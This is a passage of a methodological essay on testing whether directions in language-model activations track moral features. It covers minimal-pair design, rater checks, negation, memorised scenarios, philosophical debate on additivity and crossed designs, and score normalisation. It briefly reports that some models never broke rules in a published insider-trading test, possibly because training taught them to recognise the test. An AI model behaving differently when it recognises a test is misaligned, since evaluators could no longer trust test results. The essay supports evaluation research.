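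Matching the size of the edits matters because larger edits tend to have larger effects, whatever they are about. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes an experiment that varied incidental parts of a published scenario about insider trading and measured the effects on four models' behaviour using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1. Changing the manager's name or the stock's ticker symbol had an effect of 0.11 to 0.16, and changing the company's name or the formatting had an effect of 0.20 to 0.25. Rewording the text and restructuring its sentences had an effect above 0.53. If a tester's relevant edits rewrite whole sentences and the irrelevant ones only swap names, a direction that responds to the amount of changed text will pass the test.

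Morally irrelevant edits can also be too weak. Kilov and colleagues point out that stability is poor evidence of robustness if the added noise could hardly have changed anything. Replacing Tuesday with Thursday, for example, tests almost nothing, so a more noticeable irrelevant edit makes a better test.

A test needs several base scenarios, because a direction may work only in, say, hospital scenarios. Kilov and colleagues spread their 1,000 scenarios over 50 combinations of moral concerns in each of four social settings, with about five scenarios per combination and setting. The relevant and irrelevant edits should share the same base scenarios. Shaw and colleagues found that their distracting texts shifted models' choices by 10 to 21 percentage points on average in ambiguous dilemmas, and generally by less in clear-cut ones. A tester who made the relevant edits to ambiguous scenarios and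 the irrelevant edits to clear-cut ones could therefore mistake the effect of ambiguity for moral sensitivity.

### Asking readers what else changed

Next, raters who don't know the purpose of the test read both versions and list every difference they can infer, including what the people in the scenario wanted, how careful they were and what will probably happen next. The tester uses these lists to find out what else the changed word leads readers to assume.

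Three raters are too few to reliably catch unintended inferences. If 20% of readers would draw a particular unintended inference, the chance that at least one of *n* raters lists it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% for three raters and 89% for ten.

A single edit can change several inferences about a character. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares people and five models on a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing. The physician either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In one sample of 125 people, reporting raised the average rating for a sense of duty by 2.55 points on a six-point scale, lowered the rating for self-interest by 0.80 and raised the rating for hostility towards a colleague by 0.66. A tester who described the edit as a change in honesty would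 have missed these three effects.

People rated the physician who spoke up as no keener to help others than the one who kept quiet (a change of −0.01), but the same edit raised all five models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Human raters can therefore approve a pair that still differs in two respects for the model. Asking the model the same questions helps to catch such pairs, although its answers may not reflect everything in its activations.

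The tester then repairs or discards the faulty pairs. If raters suspect that Anna was careless in one version, both versions can state how she checked the dose. If they disagree about what happened, writing a new pair is usually quicker. The tester has to make these decisions before scoring the pairs, because discarding pairs afterwards can make almost any direction pass the test.

### By hand, from templates or with a language model

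Writing pairs by hand gives the most control, but it is slow, and every pair reflects the same writer's habits. Templates are faster, apply exactly the same edit everywhere, and make it easy to vary several features at once. For example, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 sentences from ETHICS and made 26 variants of each by systematically changing pronouns and markers of gender and number, for a total of 14,850 sentences including the originals. But 26 variants of one sentence share its peculiarities, so they are much weaker evidence than 26 separate scenarios. A flaw in a template also spoils every pair made from it.

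Language models write more varied text but need closer supervision. Sauter and Schirmer gave GPT-4o a few worked examples and told it to keep the available actions, the number of people and the main outcomes fixed. They skipped edits that made no sense, such as changing how close two people are in a dilemma with only one person. They kept 302 of the original 680 dilemmas after a manual review and the removal of those whose labels annotators had disputed. Even so, at least one edit added a new fact, the gang's further crimes in the hostage example.

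Automatic filters catch less. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 base scenarios for Kilov and colleagues, and their program rejected 318 of them, or 7%. The program required each scenario to have at least as many moral words as other words, according to their dictionary. This suited their purpose of collecting clear examples of each moral concern. Someone testing a moral direction should use nearly the opposite kind of scenario, because a direction that only tracks moral vocabulary will appear to work best on scenarios full of moral words.

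For a few hundred pairs, a reasonable compromise is to let a model draft the base scenarios, use templates for names and incidental details, and write the morally relevant edits by hand.

### Hand-written edits to Moral Stories

Fitzgerald built contrast sets from Moral Stories, which suits this kind of editing because it stores each story's social norm, situation, intention, action and consequence separately. Fitzgerald edited the first 333 stories, mostly by hand, and used ChatGPT to swap names and genders. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on each kind of edit and the drop from its 99.55% accuracy on the original test.

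| Edit | Should the label change? | Items | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names or genders | No | 324 | 100% | None |
| Social norm attached to the story | No | 333 | 98.2% | 1.4 |
| Direct moral comment | No | 227 | 77.1% | 22.5 |
| Indirect slant | No | 101 | 59.4% | 40.1 |
| Setting | Yes | 35 | 71.4% | 28.1 |
| Occupation | Yes | 15 | 53.3% | 46.2 |
| Behaviour | Yes | 107 | 51.4% | 48.1 |
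| Small change of wording | Yes | 6 | 33.3% | 66.2 |
| Object | Yes | 23 | 26.1% | 73.5 |

Among the larger groups, edits to objects, such as the candy cigarettes, lowered accuracy the most, to 26.1%, though that is only six correct answers out of 23. Fitzgerald suggests that the classifier gave more weight to settings, behaviour and occupations because they are more prominent in the stories.

Some of the classifier's errors may be due to flawed edits. In one story, Lori takes a few days at the beach to recover from a stressful job. The edited version gives Lori a newborn, has her leave it in its crib, and ends with the baby's death, so we can't tell which of these changes affected the classifier's answer. In another story, George calls an ambulance for a minor cut from a nail, and the edit makes the nail rusty. This change is small, but it is debatable whether a rusty nail justifies an ambulance,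 so an "incorrect" answer may be reasonable. A third edit turns the judge of an acting competition into the judge of a murder trial, but the final sentence still mentions "the winners of the competition".

### Loaded words

The edits with an indirect slant were supposed to change a story's tone without changing its events. In one, Murray now holds out a hand "threateningly" for a cat to sniff. In another, Pauline now tells a friend that her cookies taste terrible "out of a desire to help". The first edit changes the act from greeting the cat to threatening it, and the second changes Pauline's intention. Fitzgerald acknowledges that such phrases can imply a different context, and this probably accounts for part of the drop to 59.4%.

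A loaded word can also change a score when the facts stay the same. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding compassion to scenarios made models judge them more acceptable, by about one standard deviation. Human annotators varied much more, with average shifts from 0.3 to 1.9. A direction in such a model could respond to the warmth of the language while appearing to respond to the agent's motives.

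To check whether emotional wording, rather than the morally relevant edit, changes the score, the tester writes the edit twice, once in flat language and once in emotional language. Both versions must state the same facts about the patient. "The patient died before dawn" can be paired with "The patient died before a heartbreaking dawn", but not with "The patient died in agony before a heartbreaking dawn", because agony is an additional harm. If only the emotional version changes the score, the change is due to the adjective rather than the death.

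### A bad intention also implies a risk

Suppose Anna wanted to relieve the patient's pain in the base scenario, but wanted to hurt the patient in the edited one. Readers of the edited version will conclude that she is more likely to harm someone later. A direction that tracks expected future harm but carries no information about intentions would therefore still respond to the edit.

The tester can reduce the difference in future risk by adding "It was her last day of work before she retired" to both versions. This removes the risk to later patients but not to Anna's neighbours, so raters should also estimate how likely she is to harm someone again in each version. If their estimates still differ, the tester can measure how much the difference matters with another pair, in which Anna's intention stays bad and only her opportunities to harm people change. She retires that evening in one version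 and starts a permanent job on the ward in the other. If a direction responds strongly to this pair, it is sensitive to future risk, and the tester should be cautious about concluding that it tracks intent.

### "Shame him" and "shave him"

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses small edits that have large moral effects. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios and people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the model did well because the scenarios resembled its training text. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios to give it a very different meaning.

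They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times, after seeing some example ratings: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur, which is that Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. They told both the people and the models that strange words were not errors.

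| Rater | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average size of shift | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

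On the original items, the models were almost indistinguishable from people. On the reworded items, people changed their ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini by 0.42. People's average rating switched between ethical and unethical for eight of the 30 items, and GPT-4o-mini's for none. The results for Llama and Centaur are less clear. Their correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 did not differ significantly from the human 0.54 after correction for multiple comparisons, but a separate analysis found that their ratings changed differently from people's.

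The size of the shifts is a better measure here than correlation, which mostly reflects the order of the items. A model can preserve that order while losing the contrast that matters. In Wu and Dreher's experiment, a small Llama model rated the moral character of the physician who kept silent at 4.09 and that of the one who went to a newspaper at 4.08, yet its average ratings for the four versions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's.

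The individual items show how much a good pair can reveal, and how a pair can fail.

| Change | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor → mosquito | −2.36, 1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60, −1.35 | 3.86, 3.81 |
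| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78, 1.24 | −3.96, −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair cross → into a busy intersection | 3.32, 1.76 | 3.76, 3.60 |

Changing "shame" to "shave" alters one letter and moves the human average by 3.42 points. The two sentences have the same length and grammar and almost the same vocabulary, so a direction that responds only to topic or style would score them almost the same. But the edit changes consent as well as intent, because a man being shaved, unlike one being shamed, has probably agreed to it. The pair is therefore a very good test of whether a direction responds to anything moral, but it can't separate intent from consent. The edit to the prisoners avoids this problem because it changes only whether they deserved their convictions.

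Replacing the elderly neighbor with an elderly mosquito makes the act harmless, but it also makes the text bizarre, because people do not normally describe mosquitoes as elderly or hold elevators for them. A shift in score could reflect either change. To tell which, the tester could replace the neighbor with an elderly ventriloquist, who is nearly as unexpected as the mosquito but has as strong a claim to the elevator as the neighbor. If the ventriloquist changes the score as much as the mosquito does, surprise is the more likely cause. Raters can also judge how plausible each version is, and the tester can drop pairs in which one version is much stranger than the other.

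People seem to have struggled with some of the reworded items too. The standard deviation of their ratings rose for 28 of the 30 items, from an average of about 1.6 to 2.2. Some of this increase reflects moral disagreement, such as over releasing convicted prisoners. But raters on average considered it fairly ethical to help a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which suggests that many misread the sentence as the more familiar one about helping him across.

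Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording instead of similar meaning. Their results also fit a model that takes "shave" for a misprint, despite the instructions, or one that has learned the original items from published studies. Asking the model who or what the door closed on would help to separate these explanations. A model that answers "a neighbor" missed the edit, while one that answers "a mosquito" and still rates the act at −3.28 read the edit but misjudged the act. Tests of directions should include such a question for every pair, because a direction can't reflect a fact that the model has missed.

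All four models are old, and no direct replication on current ones seems to have appeared. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) discusses the result alongside a slightly more optimistic study, in which some carefully prompted models approximated the distribution of human answers to social science questions. The five models that Wu and Dreher tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did respond to the physician's decision, and three changed their ratings of moral character more than people did. But that edit was much more conspicuous than a single-letter change, so these results don't show whether current models share GPT-4o-mini's indifference to rewording. Running the 30 items on a new model is inexpensive, but they have been public since 2025, so a good result on newly written items would be more convincing.

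### Missed negation

Many natural edits insert the word "not", as in "Anna did not know that the dose was double". Some models treat such sentences much as if the word were absent. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals about 14 dilemmas, and also with the negated form of each proposal. For example, one proposal was that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment, and its negated form was that the hospital should not override it. A model that rejects one should normally accept the other.

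Four small models, with one to four billion parameters, agreed with 24% of the positive proposals and 23% of the negated ones, so they disagreed about three times in four either way. Commercial models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were mostly steadier, but agreement between models fell from 73% on the positive proposals to 59% on the negated ones. Human coders found that forced agree-or-disagree answers exaggerated how often models endorsed an action, so the models are less unstable than they appear from the raw figures.

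Elkins and Chun point out that these pairs have an advantage over ordinary paraphrases because the tester knows in advance how "should" and "should not" are logically related.

The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not". The tester can write the edit as "Anna did not know that the dose was double", "Anna was unaware that the dose was double" or "Anna believed that the dose was normal". If the score shifts for the last two but not the first, the model has probably missed the "not". The third version is the safest for the main test, and the base scenario above uses it.

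Avoiding negation can make the two versions differ more in tone. "Woke" and "died" need no negation, but a direction that merely picks up emotional wording could separate them. That direction would gain little from "The patient suffered no harm" and "The patient suffered serious harm", which share their most emotional words, though one that detects negation could separate them. A set that includes both kinds of pair is therefore harder to pass by tracking only emotional wording or only negation.

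### Famous scenarios

A model's training data may include thousands of discussions of runaway trolleys, and the model may produce the usual verdict without accounting for the edit. Relevant and irrelevant edits may then both have no effect because the text still resembles the familiar problem. When the edit is irrelevant, this looks like invariance.

In the insider-trading experiment, three further models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never broke the rules in 27,000 trials with altered versions of the scenario. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, they may have a stable disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise this published test. The researchers could not tell from the results which explanation was right, so they wrote new scenarios.

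Sauter and Schirmer avoided trolley and lifeboat dilemmas for this reason and used a less famous collection. The collection was already public when 21 of their 22 models finished training, so some risk remains, but it is lower because they found no sign that people had discussed these dilemmas widely online.

To check whether a model has memorized a published scenario, a tester can give it the first half and see whether it continues with the published text. If it does, the scenario is unsuitable, but a model that doesn't reproduce the text may still have memorized the verdict. A better check is to write a new scenario with the same structure and apply the same edits to both. For the trolley problem, the new scenario could have an engineer divert floodwater from a tunnel with five workers into a tunnel with one. If the edits change the score for the tunnel scenario but hardly change it for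 the trolley problem, the model is probably relying on memorized text about trolleys.

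## When a feature's effect depends on the rest of the scenario

A well-built pair shows how a direction responds to one edit in one scenario, but the right response to the same edit may differ in another. If the score on a direction for wrongness doesn't change when a patient refuses surgery, something is probably wrong with the direction. But if a passer-by pulls a toddler out of the path of a lorry, it hardly matters whether the toddler agreed, so the score should stay the same. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about how much a single pair can prove, and the pair they argue about most has the same form as a minimal-pair test.

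### Two cousins and a bathtub

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, asked whether killing someone is worse in itself than letting someone die. The American Medical Association had endorsed the view that doctors may sometimes stop treatment and let a patient die, but may never kill. Most killings in the news seem worse than a doctor's decision to stop treatment, but they also differ from it in motive, since a murderer may want money and the doctor usually wants to end someone's pain. Rachels therefore wrote two cases that were meant to be exactly alike except that one person kills and the other lets someone die.

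Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under if necessary, and watches him drown.

Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith. If killing were worse in itself than letting die, "I only let him die" would be at least a partial defence for Jones, but it is no defence at all. Rachels concludes that the difference doesn't matter in itself in medical cases either, so a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for those reasons.

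Rachels argues that if drowning a child is no worse than letting him drown, then killing a patient is in itself no worse than letting the patient die. His argument assumes that a feature which matters in itself matters wherever it appears. A tester makes the same assumption if they run one pair about consent, see no shift, and conclude that the direction has failed the test.

### Does each feature add a fixed amount?

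The philosopher Shelly Kagan attacked this premise in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan thought the premise depended on a further assumption, that each feature makes its own positive or negative contribution and the moral status of an act is the sum. If so, one careful pair would be enough to measure a feature's contribution, because the contribution would be the same in every other pair.

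Kagan asked why the contributions should be added rather than, say, multiplied. Suppose the wrongness of an act is the harm it does multiplied by 1 if the victim refused and by 0.2 if the victim agreed. Agreement then lowers the wrongness by 8 points when the harm is 10, but not at all when the harm is 0. Someone who tested only the harmless case would conclude that consent is irrelevant.

Kagan also pointed out that a second pair might support the opposite conclusion. Hill offers one in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*. In both versions, Jones is about to kill his young cousin with a gentle but deadly gas when he notices that an accidental leak will kill the child anyway. In one version he lets this happen. In the other he repairs the leak and then releases his own gas. Many readers will share Hill's view that the killing is at least a bit worse here. If a single pair could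 settle the matter for all cases, the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and is not worse than letting die.

Frances Kamm's principle of contextual interaction holds that "a property can behave differently in one context than in another." A feature's own influence may therefore vary from one minimal pair to another, even when everything else is held equal within each pair. This goes beyond the claim that a stronger feature can outweigh a weaker one.

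A feature's influence can also be hidden. Kamm, in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, considers the possibility that Smith's and Jones's bad intentions obscure the difference between their acts, and proposes another way to test for it. Suppose the child could still be saved, but only if the culprit made a sacrifice. Kamm thinks we could make the person who pushed the child under give up even their life, but could not demand as much of the person who merely watched. Two acts that seem equally outrageous can therefore still differ in what we may demand of the culprit. Similarly, if malice has already pushed a score close to the lowest value it ever takes, a further wrong may hardly change it.

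Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan and argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse, if anything. Dancy also describes a feature that loses its force altogether. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library.

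A score that stays the same when consent is added is correct if consent makes no moral difference in that scenario. But when a feature makes some scenarios morally better and others worse, averaging over them can hide a strong response. Suppose a tester adds the words "and enjoyed it" to ten scenarios about kindness and ten about cruelty, and the score along a direction for character rises by 1.5 in every kind scenario and falls by 1.5 in every cruel one. The average shift is zero, the same as if the score had not changed in any scenario.

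### What can be said for single contrasts

If features could behave in any way in a new context, nobody could learn anything from a pair. Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, a review of one of Kamm's books, defends Rachels on these grounds. He points out that every pair holds some features fixed, so a critic can always object that the difference might matter if one of them changed. Critics therefore have to explain *why* it would matter in one setting and not in the other. Both of Rachels's cousins die in bathrooms, but it would be ridiculous to object that killing might still be worse than letting die in kitchens. Both also die through malice. It is more tempting to object that the difference might matter when the motive is kind, but that objection needs the same explanation.

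It is reasonable to demand this of testers too. Someone who wants to excuse a direction for not responding to the toddler's consent can explain that a toddler is not competent to give or refuse consent, but saying only that "consent may work differently in this scenario" is not enough. The tester should settle the explanation before computing the scores, as with decisions to discard faulty pairs.

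Hill also defends the method, but uses it to reach the opposite conclusion from Rachels. Hill thinks one of the two intuitions about the cousins must be mistaken, and attributes the mistake to the luck in Rachels's story. Jones escapes being a killer only because the child slipped. When a story draws attention to such luck, people tend to see less difference between the acts. Hill's opponents reply that news reports of murder have taught us to see killing as worse than it is. Hill calls this a mere possibility with no independent support, since reporters may cover killings because people already think they are worse.

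Hill also offers two looser definitions of a fair pair. The first requires the two cases to be as similar as they can be when one is a killing and the other is not. The second allows further differences if they result from the main one. A consent pair can easily meet the second definition and still mislead a tester. A patient operated on after refusing will probably be frightened. The definition allows this difference because the fear results from the missing consent, but a direction that responds only to fear would pass the test.

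### Whether additivity is a real assumption

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity, properly defined, rules out almost nothing. Brown uses an example from Graham Oddie, based on Kant, in which it is better for virtuous people to be happy but worse for vicious people to be happy. Brown gives the four combinations these illustrative values:

| | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of happiness |
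|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 | −2 |

No fixed amount for happiness fits this table. But Brown allows the "parts" of a situation to include facts such as "this person is not both virtuous and happy". There are four such facts, each ruling out one combination, and three of them are true in any given situation. Brown's formula assigns −2 to the fact that rules out virtuous and happy, 0 to the one that rules out virtuous and unhappy, 2 to the one that rules out vicious and unhappy, and 4 to the one that rules out vicious and happy. The situation of a virtuous, happy person then has the value 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, and the other three sums also match the table. Because there are four unknowns and four equations, the same method works for any values in the table.

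This result does not justify generalizing from one pair to all pairs. That generalization is valid only if happiness itself adds the same amount each time. Brown calls this assumption naive additivity and shows that it is absurd as a general rule, because it counts any shared part of two facts twice and implies that everything has a value of zero.

The result does show that additivity depends on how one describes the features. Oddie replaces "happy" with "gets what they deserve", which is true of the virtuous person who is happy and the vicious person who is unhappy. Getting what one deserves then adds 2 for both the virtuous person (6 − 4) and the vicious person (2 − 0), so the same four values are now additive. But relabelling doesn't always work. If one combination is better than the other three and those three are equally good, no pair of independent features gives an additive table.

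Once the features are fixed, additivity rules out some patterns of judgment. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes a bomb that goes off only if two switches, in London and Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both switches are up, and a villain in each city, unaware of the other, plans to flip the one there. We should panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, and stay calm otherwise. Let *x* be 1 if the London villain succeeds and −1 otherwise, let *y* be the same for Chicago, and suppose we should panic when *w₁x* + *w₂y* reaches some threshold *t*. Panicking when only one succeeds requires *w₁* − *w₂* ≥ *t* and *w₂* − *w₁* ≥ *t*, and adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*t*. Staying calm when both or neither succeed requires *w₁* + *w₂* < *t* and −*w₁* − *w₂* < *t*, which gives 0 < 2*t*. No weights and threshold satisfy all four conditions.

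Keeling mainly argues against a version of the additive model that fixes the threshold at zero. That version can represent cases where either of two reasons is enough or cases where both are needed, but not both kinds. Additivists can answer the bomb example by saying that the reason to panic is the explosion, not either villain's success. Like Oddie's appeal to desert, this answer saves additivity by choosing a new feature.

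### Crossing the features

The remedy is to vary two features together, so that every value of one appears with every value of the other. This is called crossing them. Take this scenario:

*Lena, a surgeon, cut Paul open and removed his infected appendix. She had studied the scans. Paul had requested the operation.*

Changing "infected" to "healthy" removes the medical benefit, and changing "requested" to "refused" removes the consent. The original scenario, each change alone, and both changes together make four versions. The table shows invented scores for these versions on a direction where a higher score means morally better.

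| | Infected appendix | Healthy appendix | Effect of medical benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul requested the operation | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Paul refused the operation | −6 | −8 | 2 |
| Effect of consent | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Let the first subscript show whether Paul consented (1 if so, 0 if not) and the second whether the operation had a medical benefit. The interaction, which is the extent to which one feature's effect depends on the value of the other, is:

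interaction = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀ = 2 − (−3) − (−6) + (−8) = 3

Consent raises the score by 8 when the operation is useful and by 5 when it is useless, so the interaction is 8 − 5 = 3. Medical benefit raises the score by 5 with consent and by 2 without it, which gives the same interaction, 5 − 2 = 3. If each feature added a fixed amount, the interaction would be zero.

In this example, the surgeon's medical reason has a larger effect when the patient has consented. A tester who ran only one pair would have reported the effect of consent as 8 or 5, depending on which appendix the scenario mentioned.

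If consent always adds the same list of numbers *u* to the activation at some layer, and medical benefit always adds the same list *v*, then projecting onto a direction *d* adds d·u to the score for consent and d·v for benefit, and the interaction is exactly zero. The interaction can be nonzero only if the activation contains something specific to the combination. For example, if a third list *w* appears only when the patient consents *and* the operation is useful, the interaction is d·w. An interaction of zero may therefore mean only that the model has not yet combined the two facts at that layer, so it is worth checking later layers before concluding that the direction is at fault.

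Testing for interactions can also show that a morally irrelevant edit affects the score even when its average effect is zero. Suppose consent raises the score from −6 to 0 when the patient is called Paul, but only from −4 to −2 when he is called Ahmed. Changing the name from Paul to Ahmed raises the score by 2 when the patient refuses and lowers it by 2 when he consents, so the average effect of the name is zero. But consent raises the score three times as much for Paul as for Ahmed. Testing every combination of name and consent reveals this difference. The test needs no new moral premise, because if the name is morally irrelevant, it should not change how much consent matters.

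Each added feature doubles the number of versions needed to test every combination, so eight features require 2⁸ = 256 versions of each base scenario. Measuring only the interactions between pairs of features takes 37 versions: the original, eight single edits and 28 double edits. Interaction estimates are also noisier than estimates of simple shifts, because they combine four scores instead of two. If the noise in each score is independent and equally large, measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple shift takes twice as many base scenarios.

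### Crossed designs with people and language models

Psychologists often cross features, as Cushman did in the stories about Jenny and the hot metal. In *The Neural Basis of the Interaction between Theory of Mind and Moral Judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) crossed belief with outcome while recording brain activity, so their experiment is especially similar to a test on activations. In one story, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The versions vary both whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison and which it really is. The researchers focused on the right temporoparietal junction, a region near the back of the brain that becomes more active when people think about what others believe.

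The region responded in all four versions, but the effect of Grace's belief depended on the outcome. The response was highest for attempted harm, when Grace thought the powder was poison but it was sugar. Hardly anyone thinks a failed poisoning is worse than a successful one, so the region's activity cannot be a simple measure of wrongness. A tester who looked only at the average effect of belief could have missed its dependence on the outcome. The same pattern in a direction's scores would suggest that the direction tracks what the agent believes, or the mismatch between belief and fact, rather than how wrong the act is.

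In *Off The Rails*, Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues crossed three features of a scenario: whether the harm was a means to a good end or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to prevent it. This gave eight conditions. GPT-4 filled in a template for 50 scenarios, and a program assembled the pieces into 400 items. In one item, an urban planner demolishes a historic building to make way for a hospital.

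A hundred people rated items from ten of the scenarios on five-point scales. They rated the harm as less intended when it was a side effect (by 0.33 points) and when it would have happened anyway (by 0.13). Whether the agent acted made no clear difference. None of the three features clearly affected how permissible people found the behaviour, which doesn't match earlier research. The two models tested, GPT-4 and Claude 2, were both from 2023. On the same ten scenarios, GPT-4's ratings of intention shifted more than people's did, by 0.85 and 0.75 points, but its ratings of permissibility were inconsistent. Claude 2 showed no clear pattern on either question.

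The scenarios were not true minimal pairs. GPT-4 wrote separate stories for harm as a means and harm as a side effect, and lab members rated the harm 4.1 out of 5 when it was a means and 2.8 when it was a side effect. The benefits differed by the same amount. Fränken and colleagues attribute the unexpected permissibility results to the uneven harm. The contrast between acting and failing to act was also unclear in some items. In one "failure to prevent" item, a teacher introduces a tiring new programme and then does not prevent it, so the teacher is responsible for the harm either way.

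Their analysis estimated the average effect of each feature but no interactions, so it left much of the crossed design's value unused. On average, people rated side effects as 0.09 points more permissible than means. That average could reflect an effect of 0.18 when the harm was avoidable and zero when it was inevitable, as people might expect if they think the distinction stops mattering once the harm is certain. It could just as well reflect effects of 0.50 and −0.32. The data from the eight conditions could distinguish these possibilities.

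### What the tester has to assume

Labeling consent as morally relevant means only that it can matter. Once the tester accepts that its effect varies between scenarios, a direction can pass very easily, since responding to consent in one scenario out of 20 is enough. To fail a direction, the tester must predict which scenarios consent matters in. That prediction is a stronger moral assumption than relevance alone, and each added detail makes it stronger.

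A tester might predict the order of Lena's four operations from best to worst. There are 24 possible orders, so a correct prediction would be fairly impressive, but choosing an order comes close to giving verdicts on the operations. The order also doesn't determine the sign of the interaction. With the scores in the table, the interaction is 3. Raising the score for the requested but useless operation from −3 to 1 keeps the order the same but changes the interaction to −1. To predict the sign, the tester also has to judge whether one gap between scores is wider than another.

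Such judgements are hard to defend, and whether there is an interaction at all can depend on the scale of the score. Suppose a scenario scores 1 with neither of two features, 2 with either one alone, and 4 with both. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, but if we take logarithms to base 2, the scores become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is zero. Nobody knows whether equal steps along a direction correspond to equal steps in wrongness. But if a feature raises the score in one context and lowers it in another, it will still do so on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

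The safest predictions are about whether a feature raises the score, lowers it or has little effect. A competent adult's refusal of surgery should lower the score for operating, while a toddler's refusal to leave the road should make little difference to the score for carrying them off it. Enjoyment should raise an agent's character score when the agent is comforting someone and lower it when the agent is tormenting them. Few people would dispute these patterns, and a direction that responds only to words such as "refused" or "enjoyed" would fail to reproduce them.

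People's judgements are a poor source of subtler predictions, because some of the interactions in them are mistakes by people's own standards. Norcross gave students a case in which someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing six people by sending a man on motorised roller skates into its path, which kills him. When the case also included two intermediate options, one that would kill three people and one that would kill two, between 75% and 85% of each class said using the man was permissible. Without those options, between 65% and 75% of every class but one said it was impermissible. Yet every student said the extra options made no moral difference.

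On Dancy's view, a feature's effect can change whenever any other detail changes, so a pattern found in 20 scenarios may not hold in the next one. A tester who accepts this has to decide what effect consent has in each new scenario, and will need almost as many moral judgements as someone who labels every scenario right or wrong.

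## Measuring how a direction responds to the pairs

After writing the pairs and setting the predictions, the tester runs every scenario through the model and turns the activations into scores. A good direction can fail if the tester reads the activations at a badly chosen position, and averaging the scores can let a poor direction pass.

### The score and the score shift

Let *w* be the direction and *h(x)* the activation that the model computes for a text *x*. The projection *w·h(x)* has no natural unit, because activations are much larger in some models and layers than in others. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations of two models and found that moral probes in one model withstood about 2.3 times as much noise as those in the other before failing. Scaling the noise to the size of each model's activations reduced this ratio to about 1.2, so most of the gap came from the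 difference in activation size.

The tester can avoid this problem by dividing by σ, the standard deviation of *w·h(x)* over the base scenarios:

s(x) = w·h(x) / σ

For an edited scenario *x′*, the score shift is then:

s(x′) − s(x) = w·(h(x′) − h(x)) / σ

If σ is 4 and an edit lowers the projection from 10 to 7, the shift is −3/4 = −0.75, or three quarters of the typical spread between scenarios. The base scenarios need to be varied, because if they are nearly alike, σ is tiny and even small shifts look large.

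A probe adds a constant to the projection, which cancels when we subtract one scenario's score from the other's. Converting the total into a probability, however, distorts the shifts. Raising the total from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, while raising the total from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Xu and colleagues found that their probes were often very confident even when they were wrong, so the conversion could easily hide a real shift. The tester should therefore compare projections rather than probabilities.

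### Where to read the activation

Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. If two scenarios first differ at the 31st word, their first 30 activations are identical, and the shift in score at any of those positions is zero.

In the 40-word scenario about Anna that ends with the town electing its mayor, her name is in the first sentence, and the edits to belief, consent and outcome all come later. A tester who read the activation at the end of the first sentence would find that only changing the name moved the score. Almost any direction would produce this result, even though it looks like the clearest evidence against the direction being tested.

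Averaging over all positions causes a subtler problem. For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then projecting gives the same result as projecting at each of the *n* positions and averaging the scores, which is the form in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026):

average score = (1/n) × Σⱼ w·hⱼ

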